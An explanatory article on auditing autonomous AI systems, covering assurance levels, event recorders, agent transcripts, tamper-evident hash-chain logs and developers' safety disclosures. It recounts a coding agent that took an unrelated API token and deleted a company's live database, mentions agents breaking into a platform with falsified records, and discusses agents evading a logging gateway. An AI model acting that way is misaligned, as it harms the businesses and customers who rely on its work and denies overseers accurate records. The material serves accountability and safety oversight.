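# Auditing Autonomous Systems: Transparency, Methods and the Capacity to Inspect AI

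## What does it mean to audit an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Examples include self-driving cars, delivery robots and AI agents, which run on a language model and use software tools such as a browser or a terminal. Auditing such a system means comparing evidence about it, or about the organisation behind it, with stated criteria and reporting a conclusion. The practice takes most of its vocabulary from financial auditing and from the inspection of management systems in industry, and some of that vocabulary is poorly suited to machines that learn.

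An accident in April 2026 illustrates these terms. PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent then looked for an API token (a string of characters that works as a password between programs), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. In nine seconds, the command deleted the storage volume that held the live database.

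Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of its data, and on Saturday morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane confirmed on Monday that the missing data was back. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps disaster backups offsite and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable.

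Several people now have reason to ask what happened, and the same answer will not serve them all.

- The owner needs to know what is gone, whether it can come back, and whether any other file on the company's machines holds a token with the same power.
- A victim, here a rental firm or a driver at its counter, needs to know whether a booking still exists and who answers for the loss.
- A regulator would ask whether this was one accident or part of a pattern, and whether the vendors had described their safeguards truthfully. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands harmful to live systems.
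- The engineer who has to prevent a repeat needs the most detail: the sequence of commands, the text in front of the model at each step, the versions of the model and its rules, and the permissions on the token.

### Transparency, explanation, evaluation

Transparency is the availability of accurate information to a particular group of people who need it. The IEEE 7001 standard, for example, sets separate levels of transparency for different groups. Railway's public documentation stated that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, but this information had not reached Crane, who was relying on those backups.

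Explainability is a different property, which concerns whether a person can understand how the system arrived at what it did. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it generated a list of the safety rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this text a confession, but that gives it too much credit. A language model answers questions about its own past conduct the way it answers other questions, by generating likely text from its context, and nothing guarantees that this text describes the process that led to the command. Anyone with the rules on file can check the claim about the rules, but the claim about guessing can't be verified from the text alone.

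*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system and the processes around it to be examined systematically and independently against set standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. This depends on things such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs (time-ordered records of a system's inputs, actions and state). By this measure, the PocketOS accident does well on the deletion command, since Crane and Abdelwahab both published the same one despite their opposed interests. It does badly on whether Railway let users limit what a token could do. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to do this, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the procedure for creating one did not make the choice obvious. The two accounts alone cannot settle the matter, but an outsider with access to Railway's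 system as it stood that week could do so quickly.

An evaluation tests what a model or system can do or tends to do. By Crane's account, Railway's chief executive first replied that this should not be possible and "We have evals for this." Railway may have had them, but a test result applies only to the situations the test covered, and it becomes part of an audit only when somebody compares it with a requirement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the term *verification* for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit will usually include both evaluations and verification.

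### The parts of an audit

The international standards body ISO (2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives accountants a parallel scheme for examining things other than past financial statements, such as greenhouse gas figures or compliance with a law. Together, the two schemes give an audit seven parts: subject, criteria, evidence, method, auditor, conclusion and reader.

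If PocketOS had ordered an audit of its coding agent in March 2026, the subject would have had to be the agent as installed, together with the files it could read and the tokens in those files. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 alone would have missed the token. "The agent is safe" would not work as a criterion, because the IAASB rules out vague expectations. It asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different auditors in similar circumstances would measure in a reasonably consistent way. "No command from the agent can delete live data unless a person has approved that command" comes much closer to meeting these requirements. A company can take such a criterion from its own policies, a contract or the law.

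The evidence would include the agent's configuration, the permissions on each token, and the transcripts (logs of the agent's individual runs). IAASB's methods apply with little change: inspection, observation, confirmation with outside parties, recalculation, re-performance, analysis of trends and ratios, and inquiry (asking people). Re-performance here could mean giving the agent a task with a deliberate credential mismatch, in a copy of the environment where a deletion harms nobody. The auditor then concludes whether the criterion holds. The conclusion is written for whoever will act on it, and IAASB normally requires at least one reader besides the party responsible for the subject. For PocketOS, that might be the rental firms or an insurer.

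### Who audits, and what they may see

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it. For example, a customer might inspect a supplier, as PocketOS could in principle have done with Railway. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certifier or a public authority, examines the organisation.

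Contracted audits don't fit neatly into this scheme. ISO counts work done on behalf of an organisation as internal, so an outside firm that a company hires to check its own systems may still be doing a first-party audit. The contract matters even when the hired firm reports to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so on terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The accountants' rules allow the responsible party to engage the auditor, so payment by the audited company does not in itself disqualify an auditor. ERA's *Audit*, a definition on the European Union Agency for Railways website, sets a narrower minimum condition, that auditors not be responsible for what they audit.

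Internal audits come early, while the developer can still change the design. But according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not regard them as independent and seldom learn the results. External audits address these problems, but if they come only after release, some of the harm may already have happened.

What an auditor can find also depends on access to the model. Black-box access only allows the auditor to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model or its chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes to itself while working towards an answer or action. White-box access covers the full model, including its weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how it turns input into output. PocketOS could read its own rules and the agent's commands, but had no access to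 the weights of the model it was paying for.

These three degrees cover only access to a model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. The distinction matters in practice. For example, the PocketOS accident depended on the permissions of one token, which an auditor could not have discovered by studying the weights of Claude Opus 4.6.

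### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors offer two levels of assurance, *reasonable* and *limited*, which differ in how much engagement risk the auditor accepts. The IAASB defines engagement risk as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance allows a higher risk, but the work must still raise the reader's confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

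A reasonable-assurance report states a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with a given law. A limited-assurance report states that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity has not complied. The value of that second statement depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched, and a limited-assurance search is lighter. The auditor may select fewer items, use quarterly figures instead of monthly ones, and rely on questions to staff, with little or no testing of controls.

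The difference between limited and reasonable assurance would probably have been decisive in the imaginary March audit. An auditor working towards limited assurance might have asked Crane what each stored token was for. Crane believed that this token only managed web domains, and the auditor would have repeated that mistake in the report in good faith. Reasonable assurance would have called for testing the control, for instance by trying the token on a dummy volume.

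Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, according to IAASB, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. IAASB also says that the level of assurance ordinarily cannot be quantified. Two of its rules are directly relevant to AI companies that restrict what auditors see. If a party to the audit withholds evidence that the auditor needs, a clean conclusion is not appropriate for either reasonable or limited assurance. And an auditor who fails to gather enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

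### Why learned systems are harder to audit

Railway's side of the accident was ordinary software. Its interface ran any deletion request with a valid token at once, and a programmer could find that rule by reading the code. But nobody wrote a line telling the agent to delete a volume when credentials do not match. That behaviour came from the model's weights, a long list of numbers, none of which is an instruction that an auditor can look up. PocketOS and Cursor had written rules against destructive actions, but these were given to the model as text, which makes some actions less likely without blocking any. Crane therefore argues that the token system and the interface have to enforce the rules.

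*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a workshop co-organised by Germany's information security office, lists three difficulties that classical software does not pose to the same degree. First, the space of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, for example, allows 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, different inputs just 100 fragments long. Second, behaviour depends heavily on the training data, so errors or deliberate tampering there can have grave effects later. Third, the inner structure of most systems is hard for humans to interpret, though researchers have since learned to read parts of it.

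Agents make auditing harder. They commonly pick each next fragment of text partly at random, so the same task can end differently on two runs, and a small change in the setting can also alter the outcome. They also act over many steps and through tools that other companies run. It is normal for a coding agent to look for a credential or call a provider's interface. Railway's system received a request with a valid token and treated it like one from a human's script. The harm came from the combination of these actions, so a check on any single component could easily have missed it.

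Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model, the surrounding software or both. They propose that findings come with explicit conditions for their validity and expire when those conditions are no longer met. Railway, for example, changed its interface within days of the accident so that every deletion now waits 48 hours, and an audit report from the week before would no longer describe the system accurately.

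Some of the difficulty comes from poor record-keeping rather than machine learning itself, because auditors cannot recover information that nobody recorded. Verma and colleagues describe developers who regard documentation of data and testing as slow and optional, and companies that lack proper logging.

### From principles to audits of companies

Demand for such examinations grew out of particular cases and general principles at about the same time. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that the American justice system used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and reported bias against defendants of colour. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference of researchers in California, was that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission gave auditability a key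 role in holding AI systems and their makers accountable.

In *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) argued that principles for governing AI were often impractical because of the cost of enacting and enforcing them. They proposed independent audits, which would include an assessment of risks in advance, an audit trail during operation, and a check that the system adheres to the law of the place where it runs. Audit methods lagged behind this proposal. When Berghoff and colleagues scored the state of the art a year later, traceability and risk management came out best, because auditors could extend techniques they already had. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. The group acknowledged that its scores were rough estimates based on its own experience.

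By January 2026, proposals had expanded from auditing AI systems to auditing the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues focus on frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that an auditor who tests one model in isolation can misjudge the overall risk, because a model used only inside the company can still do harm and thieves can steal a model that has passed every test. They propose that auditors examine information security, internal use and how a company makes safety decisions, and label each report with one of four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on it.

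## What must a system record so that its actions can be reconstructed?

Accident investigators depend on what someone arranged beforehand to record. The PocketOS accident left a clear record of the command that deleted the database but a poor record of the permissions that allowed it, which is why the dispute over Railway's tokens stayed open. Robot engineers faced this problem years before the makers of AI agents did. They borrowed the idea of the flight recorder, which large aircraft have carried since 1958, and then had to decide what a recorder should store when the machine makes its own decisions.

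### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a standard for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. IEEE, an international engineering association, published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The standard has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, agencies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained, when the standard was still a draft, that the test at each level is whether a particular property is demonstrably present.

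For users, level 1 requires a manual and level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" For bystanders, level 1 requires the machine to identify itself as a machine. Certifiers get documents on how the maker tested the system, and lawyers get evidence such as an ethical risk assessment. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply claiming compliance would be misleading.

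Each level of the investigators' scale includes the ones below it. One of the paper's examples is a fictional hospital cleaning robot. Suppose this robot knocks over a drip stand beside a patient's bed one night.

| Level | What the draft asks for | What the investigators would have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Statements from the patient and staff |
| 1 | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot | A replay of the robot turning into the stand |
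| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The distances its sensors measured, any stop command, and the movement of each wheel |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions | An entry showing that the robot decided to turn left |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The reason for the turn: an obstacle on the right |
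| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log | Readings, decisions and movements on one timeline |

At level 2, the investigators would have to infer the robot's decision from how its wheels moved. At level 4, they could check whether there really was an obstacle on the right, and so tell a faulty sensor from a faulty rule. The robot's fictional maker settles for level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, but neither reason would hold for an AI agent.

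Level 3 was ambitious in 2021 because there was no general recording standard for robots. Automated cars now have one, IEEE 1616.1 (IEEE, 2023). Level 4 is harder because the recorder needs access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's software interface does not normally expose.

### Recorders in robots and cars

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, argued the same year in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* that operating an autonomous system without one should be illegal.

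*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed draft specification for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder holds one record about the robot, including its maker and the contact details of a responsible person; one record about the state of the log; and a long series of operating records. An operating record can contain sensor readings, camera images, users' commands, and a code for the robot's latest decision with a reason in words. It can also contain the position the controller set for a motor and the position the motor reached, which helps to distinguish a bad command from a jammed wheel.

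The sample record in the draft is from a small wheeled robot turning left. Six of its eight infrared sensors read 0.05, while the other two, which are next to each other, read 0.23 and 0.15. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected", so a reader can compare the stated reason with the readings. But the draft makes nearly all these fields optional, so an operating record with little more than times and a checksum would formally satisfy it.

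*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of such a recorder in an investigation of staged accidents. In February 2024, volunteers acted out two accidents in a mock warehouse. In the first, a worker in a powered exoskeleton scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, the same worker was alone, lifting a box, when the exoskeleton lost power and the box hit him. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed the cast and studied the log, which was designed to hold twelve values per second.

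All the recorded values dropped to zero at the moment of the second accident, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. They could not establish whether the worker had pushed his colleague in the first accident. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, but it was missing the muscle sensor data because of a fault that day. This was a single staged case, so it is weak evidence of how often recorders settle such questions, but it shows how a gap in a log can go unnoticed until somebody needs the data.

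The law requires recorders in cars. The older type, the event data recorder, saves data from a short period around a crash, which according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) may be as little as 30 seconds, compared with 17 to 25 hours for an aircraft's recorder. When a computer can drive, investigators also need to know whether the person or the computer was in control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) therefore requires a second recorder in cars with an automated lane-keeping system, which can steer, accelerate and brake at up to 130 km/h.

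This recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure, and at several other events. Each entry has a type, a reason where one applies, a date, and a time accurate to one second. If the system switched off, for example, the entry records whether this was done through a button, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use at the time. The data must survive a crash as severe as those in standard crash tests and remain retrievable without the car's main power supply.

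The required entries do not include what the car's sensors perceived. If the car hit a stationary lorry, the entries could show that the system was driving but not whether it had detected the lorry. SAE's industry guide, *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)*, goes further, recommending 39 data elements that cover what the system "saw" and "did".

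A new UN regulation for fully automated driving, adopted in June 2026, makes a recorder compulsory (UN News, 2026). The guidance behind the recorder rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, combines time-stamped events with continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. A later proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would also require camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object.

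### What an agent's transcript needs

An AI agent has no wheels or motors, and its transcript consists mostly of text. To reconstruct a run like the one at PocketOS, an investigator would need at least seven things:

- The model version, together with the version and settings of the software around the model, because vendors change both.
- The instructions, meaning all the text the model received, including the developer's hidden instructions and any project rules. Agent software often summarises earlier text to save space, and in that case the transcript needs the summary as well as the original, since the model acted on the summary.
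- Every tool call exactly as the agent sent it, and every result exactly as it came back, including error messages.
- The permissions attached to each credential at the moment of use. At PocketOS, this field would have shown that a token its owner associated with web domains could also delete live data.
- Approvals: who allowed which action, when, and what the screen told them about it. If nobody was asked, the transcript should show that too.
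- Identity: which agent acted, in which run, and on behalf of which person or company.
- The time of each step, from a clock that can be compared with other clocks. The ethical black box stores both the robot's time and its own in case they differ. An agent's run may involve the clocks of several companies.

Some of these items already appear in official guidance for AI systems in general. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests that government bodies log the system version and any modification, including who made it, on what authority and why. It treats recording inputs and outputs as optional, but for an agent, leaving them out would remove most of the evidence of what it did.

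Identity needs particular care because agents act through other companies' systems, which, like Railway's, may not distinguish an agent's request from a person's. An agent identifier is a label attached to each request that identifies which agent sent it and for whom. If the company running the agent and the company receiving the request both store this identifier, an investigator can match the agent's transcript to the receiving company's server log line by line. When one agent starts others, each needs its own identifier and a link to the agent that started it. A label that an agent writes into its own requests is easy to copy or omit, so a trustworthy identifier has to be tied to a credential that a separate system issues and can withdraw.

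Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purpose is to let people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. The Act mostly lets developers choose which fields to record, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

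Articles 19 and 26 require developers and the organisations using their systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by existing safety law. A general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

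### Detecting changes to a log

A log is only useful as evidence if nobody can edit it undetected. The ethical black box draft asks for each record to carry a non-cryptographic checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. This catches accidental damage but does little to stop a forger, who can alter the record and calculate a new checksum. UN Regulation 157 requires "adequate protection against manipulation" and leaves the method to the manufacturer.

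One common method is a hash chain. A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length number, and even a small change to the text almost certainly produces a different number. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so it depends on every earlier entry as well.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. A number stands for each entry's text. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry's number, and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as 0.

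| Entry | Text | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens file | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent deletes volume | 47 | 7 × 12 + 47 = 131 | 31 |
| 3 | Agent reports task complete | 35 | 7 × 31 + 35 = 252 | 52 |

Suppose a forger later changes entry 2 to "Agent reads volume", which has the number 20. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 12 + 20 = 104, which gives a hash of 04, but the log has 31. The forger could replace the 31 with 04, but then entry 3 fails, because 7 × 4 + 35 = 63 and the log has 52. If the forger replaces that hash too, the chain is consistent again, and the change is detectable only if somebody else, such as an insurer or an auditor, holds a copy of the original final hash, 52. Whoever holds that copy could also detect that entries had been cut from the end of the log.

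The toy function is too weak for real use because different texts can easily give the same hash. Changing 47 to 147, for example, leaves the hash at 31. With SHA-256, finding a second text with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

Now suppose that entry 2 was false from the start, recording a read when the agent had deleted the volume. The hashes are 12, 04 and 63, and the insurer's copy is also 63. Every check succeeds, because a hash chain can show only that a record hasn't changed since it was created, not that it was accurate.

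For both reasons, the recorder needs to be out of reach of the system it records. If PocketOS had kept its agent's log on the volume that the agent deleted, the log would have been lost with the customers' bookings. At a minimum, an agent should be able to add entries but not change or delete any, and no credential it can find should open the log's storage. Falsified records were part of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

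It is better still if a separate program writes the log instead of the agent. All the agent's commands can pass through this program, called a gateway, which copies each command and response. The agent then can't misreport a command that the gateway has recorded. It might still find a route around the gateway, which is one reason to compare the log with records held by other companies. The ethical black box follows a related rule that data may flow only from the robot to the recorder. Its designers acknowledge that a robot that consulted the recorder to explain its own actions would break this rule.

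The operator may also have a motive to alter the log, especially after an accident. A gateway run by PocketOS would protect the log from the agent but not from PocketOS. The outside copy of the latest hash is most useful in this case, and sending one every few minutes requires almost no resources.

### The costs of recording

The most obvious limit on recording is storage. In the ethical black box draft, the example camera saves an image of 307,200 bytes every ten seconds. A robot running continuously would produce about 2.7 gigabytes of these images a day, and roughly 480 gigabytes in six months. Recorders therefore usually overwrite their oldest data. The recorder under UN Regulation 157 needs much less storage because it logs only events, and a footnote to the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. The car parts industry has argued against requiring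 much more. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that excessive retention duties would inflate cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. CLEPA represents suppliers who would pay some of those costs, but keeping more data does make storage more expensive, particularly for video.

Privacy is a harder problem because investigators often need the details that identify people. The UN rules for ordinary crash recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash. Recorders under Regulation 157 do store dates and times, but where national law requires it, a combined download from both types of recorder must replace them with the number of seconds before the crash. This preserves the order of events while making the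 data harder to connect to a person.

Agent transcripts can contain customer records, private messages and working passwords. A complete transcript of the PocketOS run would have included the token, which any reader could have reused. The gateway can replace each secret with a code that identifies it without revealing it. Deletion requests also cause a problem, because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. To avoid this, the operator can keep personal data in a separate store and put only a hash in the chain, computed from the data and a random value so that nobody can recover the data by guessing. The operator can then delete the data and the random value without breaking the chain.

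An agent's transcript takes up little storage, so the scarce resource is usually the reader's time. At 250 words a minute, a transcript of 100,000 words takes almost seven hours to read. A company with a thousand such runs a day would need more than 800 people reading full-time. Williams, Cloete and colleagues argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that transparency is not enough unless someone can understand the information it provides. Tools that search transcripts or replay them on a timeline help, as does a second model that flags suspicious passages for a person to read. But that model can miss things, so an investigator still needs the full transcript to check its selection.

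Even a complete and honest log may leave the reason for an action unclear. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple event recorders in driverless cars showed what went wrong but not why. The hospital robot's log can record the actual condition in its program that triggered the turn. A language model has no such condition to record. Its chain of thought may contain a reason, but this is not always a reliable account of what produced the action. A similar concern about explanations in general arose during the drafting of IEEE 7001, because an explanation generated by the system is already an interpretation and can introduce errors.

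A good transcript gives engineers another way to investigate why the agent made the deletion. They can restore the situation just before the deletion in a harmless copy of the environment, run the agent from that point a hundred times, and then repeat the runs with one thing changed, such as the wording of a rule or the error message about the credential. If the deletions become much rarer, that detail probably mattered. Engineers need the exact text the model received to do this, and the vendor must still offer the same version of the model.

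## What do developers disclose to the public?

The company that runs an AI agent can read its transcripts, but customers, journalists and voters usually can't, so they rely on what the developer chooses to publish. For the most capable models, developers mainly publish system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that companies also use the older term "model card". A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and California now requires large developers to have one. A risk report gives the developer's argument about how much danger its models pose at a given date.

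| Document | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Results on public tests, if the developer offers the model and has published the test settings | Results on private tests, and any tests the developer ran but left out |
| Safety framework | What the developer has promised, and how the promises differ between versions | Whether staff follow the policy |
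| Risk report | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence in the report | Unpublished evidence, including any that points the other way |

System cards come out when a model is released, but a developer may use a model for its own research for months without releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that reports tied to releases can miss such uses, and suggests a separate periodic report as one solution.

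### Test results in system cards

An accurate test score in a system card can still mislead readers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how three developers reported tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It checks the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to interpret such tests. The checklist includes the exact model version, the number of questions, the uncertainty in the score and the performance of human experts.

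Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or in part. None met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers prompted the model, and stating what result would have disproved the conclusion. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so they weren't ignoring an agreed standard. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

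Missing details can change how readers interpret a test result. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. It scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models.

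Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test. The original chart showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

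Missing details are common outside weapons testing too. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results from 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these differences, but readers can't check this when the settings are missing.

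### Promises in safety frameworks

A framework can serve as an audit criterion if its promises are specific enough to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

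Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so low scores were likely in a young industry. But a company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, which suggests that much of the shortfall is voluntary.

Commitments to auditing were weak. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped write the framework of the company G42, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this and gives reasons for every score. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework,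 which the company replaced in February 2026.

Developers can also change their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frameworks and checked whether the developer's own announcement or list of changes would have informed readers of each important change. Eight revisions that came with such an account contained 392 important changes. For 64% of these, the account either omitted the change or mentioned its subject without making clear what had changed or in which direction. The accounts did not mention 30% of the changes even in general terms.

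Across all twelve revisions in the study, including four that xAI made without giving any account of them, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict count, they did not identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold as a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The next version dropped the 2x figure and referred only to "historical rates", but the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

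Zhu coded the changes with help from language models, and no other person independently checked the coding. Ratings by other models on a sample of the same changes often differed on whether an announcement had fully or only partly identified a change. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so the broad finding is more reliable than the exact figure. A marked-up copy showing every edit would solve most of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

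It is harder to tell from public documents whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

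Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing anything. Some of the companies do little model development and have few weights to protect. Apple had signed the commitments only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off date.

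### Transparency indexes

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on the same 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information disclosed. The indicators range from the energy used in training to the number of people using the model. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time.

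The average score was just under 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, those two companies share no information about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks. Companies in general disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, which matters because a model may have seen the answers during training.

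The average was 58 in 2024, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 2025 average. The researchers replaced or changed most of the indicators, made several stricter, and kept only nine as they were. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Still, disclosure did decline in some cases. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

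The most detailed survey of public disclosure about agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and the survey found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had some information in all eight safety fields.

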